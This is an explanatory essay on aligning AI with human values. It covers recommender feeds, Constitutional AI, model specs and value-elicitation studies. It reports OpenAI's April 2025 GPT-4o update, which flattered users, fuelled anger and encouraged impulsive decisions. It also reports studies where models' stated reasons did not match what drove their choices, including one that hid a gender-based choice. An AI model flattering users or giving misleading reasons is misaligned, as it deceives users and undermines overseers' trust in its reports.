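In transplant cases that divide people, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time on the waiting list. In their choices, a criminal record also often outweighed every other factor.

The models' answers were much more uniform than people's. Across 14 decisions, about 17% of human answers went against the most common choice. Repeated runs of a single model departed from that model's usual choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets 60 answers from one model against answers from many people, and a single person would also be more consistent than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or company would use one system repeatedly, so patients would face that system's spread of answers.

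Uniform choices can still be uncertain, so the researchers also offered the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly every kind of case, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. In Penn State's own account of the study (Fetzer, 2026), Hadi Hosseini, who led it, suggests that people may choose the coin because they do not want to accept agency. If so, they resemble the participants in the shock experiment who preferred to leave the victim to fate.

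Further training improved the models' predictions of what people chose more than their predictions of when people hesitated. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models did start to flip coins, but the person had made a choice in more than 60% of those cases, and the models missed over three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

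Some of that failure was unavoidable because the models were apparently given information only about the two patients, not about the person whose decision they were predicting. Wherever people disagreed, any answer would be wrong for somebody. The study also can't establish why the original models weigh patients as they do, because their developers publish too little about the training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

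### When behaviour is the signal

Many online services rank content by predicting what users will do, based on clicks, replies and viewing time. These data cost nothing to collect and exist for every user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have eaten them while hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

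Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each video, if the impulsive self finds it tempting, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while she is still interested.
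- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each video, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that a video tempts her into watching another.

The average session then has the following length and net value to the reflective self:

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time after she has had enough but keeps watching. If the net value would be negative, she stays away. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

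| The feed | q | p | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If one company made its videos more interesting and another made its videos more tempting, both could see sessions grow from five videos to eight, but the first would leave the user three units better off and the second would leave her three units worse off. If the second company kept making its videos more tempting, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only temptation changes, the feed that keeps people watching longest is worth nothing to them.

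The company in this model is trying to make users happy, and goes wrong only because it assumes that people watch what they want to watch. Some temptation can leave users better off if more tempting videos are also more enjoyable on reflection, but a company that maximised viewing time would still tempt them too much.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the preferences a user has on reflection as her real ones. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems reasonable for someone who regrets her evenings on the app, but less so for someone who enjoys them and merely thinks she ought to be reading.

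### What people click on and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two signals on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten picked by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to do things such as reply, share or linger. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

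The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political choices less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Clicks were therefore a passable guide to what people wanted on most subjects, but a poor one in politics.

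Some kinds of behaviour fit people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) to state their values, and used a language model to identify the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their stated values (an average correlation of 0.30). The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these had a slight negative correlation with those values (−0.15).

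Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. The correlation was close to zero for posts they replied to, and slightly negative for Democrats. People often reply to argue, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may lead X to show the user more posts like it. The evidence about replies is limited, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, and replies were about 7% of people's engagement. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

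Unlike the previous two studies, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that changed what people saw. It had 6,488 participants. The researchers had first asked 898 other people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained one algorithm to predict each answer. The algorithm trained on actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the one trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips.

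Each new participant got either a recommendation from one of these algorithms or a random article. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms made different recommendations. Except for the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
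| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that counted clicks would choose the first algorithm, which people also enjoyed more. The second did better on every question about whether the article was worth reading, and participants said they would pay more for it, $2.19 a month compared with $1.84.

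The experiment is weaker evidence against behaviour than it looks, because both algorithms learned from stated answers. When asked "How much do you actually want to read this?", people may have played down their interest in the scandal. The measures of success also favour the ideal algorithm. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions is likely to say that doing so made her better off, whether or not she changes anything about her own pension. Nobody had to pay the $2.19 or use the service again, so hypothetical bias may have raised those figures. A trial that recorded who kept using each version over a few months would be more convincing.

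### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that training combines several reward signals, which rate replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

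A thumbs-up is a stated judgment, although companies often group it with clicks and viewing time as "user data". Unlike a paid rater, the user asked the question and will live with the consequences of the answer, but she rates it before she knows what they are. For example, she can approve of a chatbot's encouragement to leave her job months before she runs out of money.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same problem. In a small user trial, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

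The testers' unease was a quick reaction they could not fully explain, but it was a better guide than the measurements. Like the experienced nurse, the testers had seen many earlier cases, whereas each user in the trial reacted to a few conversations.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. The explanation still fits the Chatbot Arena result, in which people comparing replies on a public website preferred replies that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong.

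### Where stated preferences also did badly

Quick judgments are unreliable mainly on matters a person can't check or express in the moment. She may not know whether a reply is true or how the advice will turn out, and the format may not let her express a concern for equal treatment or say that she is undecided. Behaviour is misleading because impulses and arguments are counted as approval. Training on it can also reinforce a service's earlier selections, since people can respond only to what the service shows them.

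Asking people what they want, as many critics of engagement recommend, also has problems. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten they most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's version, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion, so people may endorse their partisanship in a way they don't endorse other biases. The small selection of tweets may also be to blame, because half came from the engagement algorithm and few may have been civil posts from opponents.

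Telling a system more about the user can have a similar effect. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised more personalisation to let people choose how the chatbot behaved towards them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A chatbot told that the shopper is short of money and tired of lectures can use that information to help her find cheaper cage-free eggs, but it can also use it to placate her by saying that the hens are fine.

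Milli and colleagues improved their feed by giving priority to tweets without hostility towards political opponents when a reader had rated several tweets equally. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Readers had not asked for this rule; the researchers added it because they thought a good feed should contain less contempt.

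## AI systems given written principles or reflective answers

AI developers now write down how a system should behave and train it to comply, much as Milli and colleagues did with their feed but on a larger scale. A written principle is a stated judgment, and its writers have usually had time to consider it. But it records the views of only a few people, and a model has to interpret it.

### From a text to a trained model

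In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a method they called Constitutional AI, in which a model applies a short list of principles to its own answers. It has three steps:

1. The model drafts a reply to a question. The developers then show it one of the principles and have it criticise the draft and rewrite it. They fine-tune the model on the rewritten replies.
2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of replies to new questions. A model reads each pair next to a principle and estimates how likely each reply is to be the better one.
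3. The developers train a reward model on these estimates and use it as they would use one trained on human choices.

In the earlier egg example, 59% of raters preferred reply A, which told the shopper not to feel guilty, to reply B, which described how the hens live. Suppose a model that compares the replies using a principle about honesty gives B an 80% chance of being better. The reward model would then learn to score B about 1.39 higher than A, because ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the raters' preference would not affect the scores.

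A second principle, against lecturing people, might give B only a 30% chance. Bai and colleagues picked a principle at random for each comparison. If these two came up equally often, B's average would be 55% and its advantage only 0.20, so the model would have learned almost nothing from two clear principles about which reply to give. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to short constitutions because several principles can apply to the same reply, as in this example, and a list does not settle which has priority.

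People's unwritten judgments still matter in this method. A model learns what "honest" or "harmful" means from text people wrote, so a developer's instruction to "be honest" has roughly the word's usual meaning, including any confusion in how people use it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a long essay. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move from telling the chatbot what to do towards teaching it how to think. Anthropic uses the essay throughout training, and Claude writes and ranks training examples based on it. The essay applies to Anthropic's main public models but not to every model the company builds.

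Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), and several Claude models contributed, according to its acknowledgements. In a summary of the essay, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes the central ethical aim as making Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that handles real decisions with skill and judgment, including when it is unsure what is right.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open, to spread its confidence over several views rather than follow one moral theory, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is essentially reflective equilibrium. It also cares more about how Claude acts than about how well Claude theorises. Intuition therefore has two roles in the essay, as evidence about what is right and as a practical skill, like the experienced nurse's.

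Claude's intuitions come from human text and from training, and Anthropic does not want Claude to keep all of them. For example, most people think a white lie about a disappointing present is harmless or even kind. Anthropic wants Claude not to tell such lies at all, a standard of honesty stricter than both what most people say and what they feel.

Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's immediate request, her deeper goals, her right to make her own decisions and her long-term wellbeing. It accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Under this guidance, an assistant asked for the cheapest eggs should probably buy them, since the choice belongs to the shopper, but it should not try to make her dependent on its advice. The assistant usually has to guess what she would endorse on reflection, because she has not yet reflected on it.

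In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi, a critic of the essay, thinks that blending everyone's intuitions into something that seems wise to everyone is better than most alternatives but will not be good enough. He argues that both ordinary intuition and professional ethicists go badly wrong when a problem involves large numbers, economics or long-term strategy. This resembles Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems and has the same weakness, since somebody must decide on which problems intuition fails.

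OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". It relies more on ranking instructions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi reads the 2025 version as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones, so a user can change the chatbot's tone but not its safety rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a major revision, emphasises users' freedom to customise the model and explore ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

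Under the 2025 version, the model should also look past the literal request to what the user is trying to achieve, and it should not flatter them. But this version gives the model's own moral views a smaller role. The model may consider the benefit to humanity when it interprets the rules, but it should not set out to benefit humanity unless someone has told it to.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches differ in degree, because Anthropic also sets some absolute limits and OpenAI also expects judgment. A ranked set of rules makes behaviour easier to predict and check. Trained judgment may cope better with unforeseen cases, but if the judgment is bad, its mistakes will be harder to predict.

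### Asking the public

Both companies have asked outsiders what their written principles should say. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals on Polis, an online platform. The organisers kept statements that had support across different groups of voters, turned them into a constitution, and trained a small research model on it. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

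The public's principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the system accessible. A model trained on them did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias on a standard test. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights.

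Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the statements that won broad support in the voting, which included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". People who disagree about what the right thing is can all vote for the first statement. Selecting for broad agreement therefore favours vague statements, which the model then has to interpret.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had instead asked more than 1,000 people in many countries to rank possible replies to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. It found that the rankings mostly agreed with what its Model Spec implied. Where they did not, it made some changes to the Spec and declined others. Ranking specific replies makes it harder to hide a disagreement in a vague phrase, but in both exercises the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

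Answers to open-ended questions show more disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked to instruct an AI system in two to five sentences. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims backed by sources, others wanted expert opinions, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety limits should be.

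Participants wrote these principles with little reflection. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences. A person who didn't mention fairness may not have thought of it in time. The coding was also partly a matter of judgment, since two researchers who classified the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

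The paper also treats chatbots' continuing factual errors as a sign that current training fails to identify what people want. That does not follow, because a developer can know that users want accurate answers without knowing how to build a system that always gives them.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating people's preferences as the target of alignment, however carefully they collect them. The paper rejects the idea that a person's values amount to a ranking of outcomes that a machine could learn and satisfy. People often have no settled ranking, some of their values cannot be compared on one scale, and their preferences change. A preference also leaves out the reason behind it, and not every reason should count equally.

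They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects could agree on despite their different values. A good pharmacist, for example, follows standards that most people can accept, such as filling prescriptions accurately, warning about dangerous combinations and keeping customers' medications private. She considers a customer's preferences within those standards, without trying to work out everything he wants from life or add up the wishes of everyone in town.

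The proposal avoids some of the difficulties that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A shopping assistant could buy what the shopper asks for, answer honestly if she asks how the hens live, and take no secret commission from the egg company, all without discovering whether she really values hens. In its essay, Anthropic similarly tells Claude to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, then adjust for how it differs from a human professional.

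Pharmacists' norms developed over centuries of practice, complaints and lawsuits, whereas a general-purpose chatbot may act as tutor, friend and salesman in one afternoon. People have to agree on which norms apply to it, and they will do so by stating judgments, reacting to cases or pointing to what already works. Relying on norms for each role reduces how much a system must know about each user's values, but the people writing those norms must still decide which human responses to trust.

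### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues, at the Meaning Alignment Institute, tried to gather more reflective answers than a vote or a short survey provides. They define a value as a criterion that a person uses to make choices and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

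Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, works as follows:

1. A participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a chatbot should consider when it replies. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it may ask what good the rule protects, when she last acted on it, or what someone she admires would pay attention to.
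3. GPT-4 summarises her criteria on a "values card", which she can edit until she is satisfied.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which an invented person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants agree that she did, the researchers add a link from the first value to the second. The links form a "moral graph".

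The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for web pages. A value gains more when people judge it wiser than a high-ranking value than when they judge it wiser than a low-ranking one. Suppose people judge value P wiser than three others, and value Q wiser than P. If each of the three has a score of 1 and every value passes on 85% of its score, P scores 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 and Q scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. Q comes first although it won only one comparison and P won three. An insight that few people had can therefore rank first, but Q's position also depends on how people read one story.

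The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 links, with only one small loop in the judgments. About 97% of participants completed a card, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. Participants also rated the process more highly than similar groups rated the Polis exercise.

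Klingefjord and colleagues used the abortion question to test whether their method ranks the values of people with relevant experience more highly. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose as more people took part when the researchers ranked values by PageRank, but fell slightly when they counted direct votes. This result is weaker than it looks, because the value came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations with these women (22%), and the other conversations produced 19 different values. The ranking promoted one view among women with relevant experience, and it is unclear why that view should count as the expert one.

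The researchers also checked whether values gathered for one question suited the others. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. The result could equally mean that the cards are too general to fit any situation especially well, which would undermine the claim that they give more specific guidance than a constitution.

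The study did not train a model on the graph. Participants approved of a description of values, and they might have been less pleased with a chatbot that put it into practice.

### A reward model built from a conversation

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a separate reward model for each person, whereas a moral graph combines many people's answers. In their first study, 21 participants watched an agent collect apples on a simulated farm where the other agents each owned an orchard, and judged whether it behaved "respectfully".

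The system sorts the recorded behaviour into clusters and shows the participant a typical example from each. She says whether it is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider, such as whether the agent clears up rubbish before taking apples. She replies, and if her view has changed she can judge the examples again. Finally, the system shows her the example it is least sure about, where the language model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest. A language model then uses the complete conversation as instructions for judging new examples on her behalf.

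A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas about self-driving cars adapted from the Moral Machine. In both studies, participants also labelled 50 cases, and the researchers tested how well each method predicted those labels.

| Method | Respect on the farm | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Same language model without the reflective conversation | 59% | 53% |
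| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures are adjusted so that guessing scores 50%. The reflective conversation helped in both studies, although the second result, from nine people, is only borderline significant. The improvement is harder to attribute to reflection, because participants who answered the system's guesses also gave it more information.

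On the car dilemmas, ordinary labels worked much better than the conversation. Blair and colleagues stress that their system needed only a few examples, but the conversation took participants over 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about seven at their usual pace. On the farm, where people differed more about what mattered, the conversation gave better predictions than the labels, though it took about 16 minutes and the labels would have taken eight. Only one pair of participants there used exactly the same criteria for respect, which probably explains why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing.

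### How an interview can change or lose a value

Participants labelled the 50 cases after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The reward model may have been predicting judgments that the system had helped to form. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as refinement. Some probably were, since a person who had never thought about the rubbish may be glad to have it pointed out. Researchers could test how much the system steers people by randomly varying which features it suggests and checking whether people's definitions of respect follow the suggestions.

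The moral graph carries a greater risk of steering participants, because GPT-4 writes the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. It would be fairer to show half the participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. If most of that half also thought she had become wiser, the link between the two values would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than anyone's values.

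An interview can also translate a value into something milder. In one example from the paper, the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" corresponds to a value of helping a person find people with more wisdom and life experience. These differ, because someone can listen respectfully to a priest and then ignore his instructions. Similarly, people who begin with "Abortion is murder" may end up with a card about how to treat a frightened girl. They may sincerely endorse the card, and participants who started with slogans felt as well represented as the rest. But two people can agree on how to speak to her and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong, so some of the agreement in the graph may come from asking a question that is easier to agree on.

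Reflective methods may also favour articulate people. Everyone can vote on the stories, but a value is only included if someone has described it. GPT-4 reduces this advantage by writing the cards, so a clumsy description can produce the same text as an elegant one. But it does little for people who find it hard to remember their past choices or to talk about them to a machine. Matching a sample to the population by age, sex and politics does not ensure that quieter people have as much influence as talkative ones.

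Some values may never be written on a card. One participant in the car study decided several difficult cases by "first instinct" or "vibes". A method that uses only stated criteria would discard such reactions, including well-informed ones like OpenAI testers' unease about the flattering GPT-4o. Developers could keep the unexplained judgments as labelled examples and treat the interview as a second source of evidence, but they would still have to decide what to do when the two conflict.

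### Do models act on the principles they state?

A model may not follow the text its developer chooses. OpenAI has published a set of tests that, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Other researchers compare the principles a model has endorsed with the choices it makes. They call these "stated" and "revealed" preferences, terms borrowed from economics, but both are usually answers to questions. A model that chooses between two invented drugs has not treated anyone, so its revealed preferences are more like people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems than like their purchases.

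Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, in ten wordings each, and then gave them specific cases. They calculated the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in the cases. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten wordings but followed it in half the cases would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

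Some of these gaps are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 said it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a self-driving car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not two instead of five. Gu and colleagues count the choice not to hit two as a departure from utilitarianism, but the general question covered only sacrificing one. In another case, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, which concerns human behaviour rather than the model's values.

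More troublingly, the model in that second case chose the better-looking partner when it played "Peter" but the richer one when it played "Kate", with the same looks and income. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and did not mention her gender, the only thing about the chooser that had changed.

### The option to say "it depends"

The gap's size also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It ranked the values first by asking each model which of two mattered more, then by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

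| General questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models |
| May say "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much higher for many models |
| May say "equal" or "depends" | May say "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the general questions raised the correlation between its stated priorities and its choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. An invented example with four values shows how this can happen. Suppose the dilemmas give the order truthfulness, privacy, justice, creativity. In the general questions, the model puts the first two above the last two but has no preference within each pair. If it has to choose and both choices reverse the dilemma order, its stated order is privacy, truthfulness, creativity, justice, and the correlation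 is 0.6. If it can say "depends" and the researchers ignore those answers, each pair is tied and the correlation rises to 0.89. The model's priorities are the same in both cases, but the researchers no longer count arbitrary choices as preferences.

The last row of the table has a different explanation. When neutral answers were allowed, many models answered nearly every dilemma with "equal" or "depends", which left too few other choices to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero here does not mean that a model's choices contradicted its stated principles. A model that answers "depends" both about values in general and about each case is consistent, though unhelpful. The Moral Machine had the opposite problem because it allowed no neutral answers.

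Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further from it. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such instructions helped with three values but much less with six. The result suggests that listing a model's priorities in its prompt is a poor substitute for training. It doesn't show that constitutions fail, because a ranked list in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than months of training on a constitution.

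### Reasons that move the choice

The Peter and Kate case suggests that a model, like a person, can choose consistently and still give the wrong reason. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* with four families of fairly small models. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most.

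The researchers fitted a statistical model to each system's choices to estimate the weight it gave each attribute. Suppose the weights for drugs are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.6 for safety, 0.4 for durability and 0.3 for adherence (how easily patients keep to the treatment). Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, but one level worse on the other two. Its advantage is 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.0, so the system should choose A about 88% of the time, mainly because of efficacy. If it chose A but gave "safety" as the main reason, the researchers would count that as a mismatch.

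Their predictions matched 80% of new choices, but the systems named the inferred attribute only 61% of the time. Many mismatches were close calls like the one above. The mismatch rate was 42% when the two leading attributes were hardest to separate and 11% when one was clearly ahead. The systems almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their reasons were sensible even when they were inaccurate.

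Freedman and Toni then removed information to see what the choices depended on. In 314 cases, the stated attribute differed from the one the researchers had inferred from behaviour. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of these cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36%. The stated reason therefore had some influence, but usually less than the inferred one. Choices between software packages may not be a good guide to moral dilemmas, for which a model's training data contains far more human argument to imitate.

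In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that make them acceptable. A model might perform well by imitating moral text it has seen, which they call the facsimile problem. They recommend tests for such imitation, including unfamiliar cases and changes in detail that should or should not alter the answer.

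For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a child. This resembles stories about incest, but nobody has sex with a relative, and the child's genetic parents are not related by blood. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would be reacting to the resemblance, while one that raised the child's interest in knowing its origins would be responding to the case itself, whether or not it approved.

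The paper is a research plan, so it does not report how competent current models are. It also notes that reasonable people and cultures disagree, which makes a single answer key unsuitable for systems used worldwide. A tester can change a detail, such as the sex of the person choosing, the number of people on the track or the health of the hens, and record whether a model's answer changes. But on many moral questions, people in different places would disagree about whether that detail should matter.
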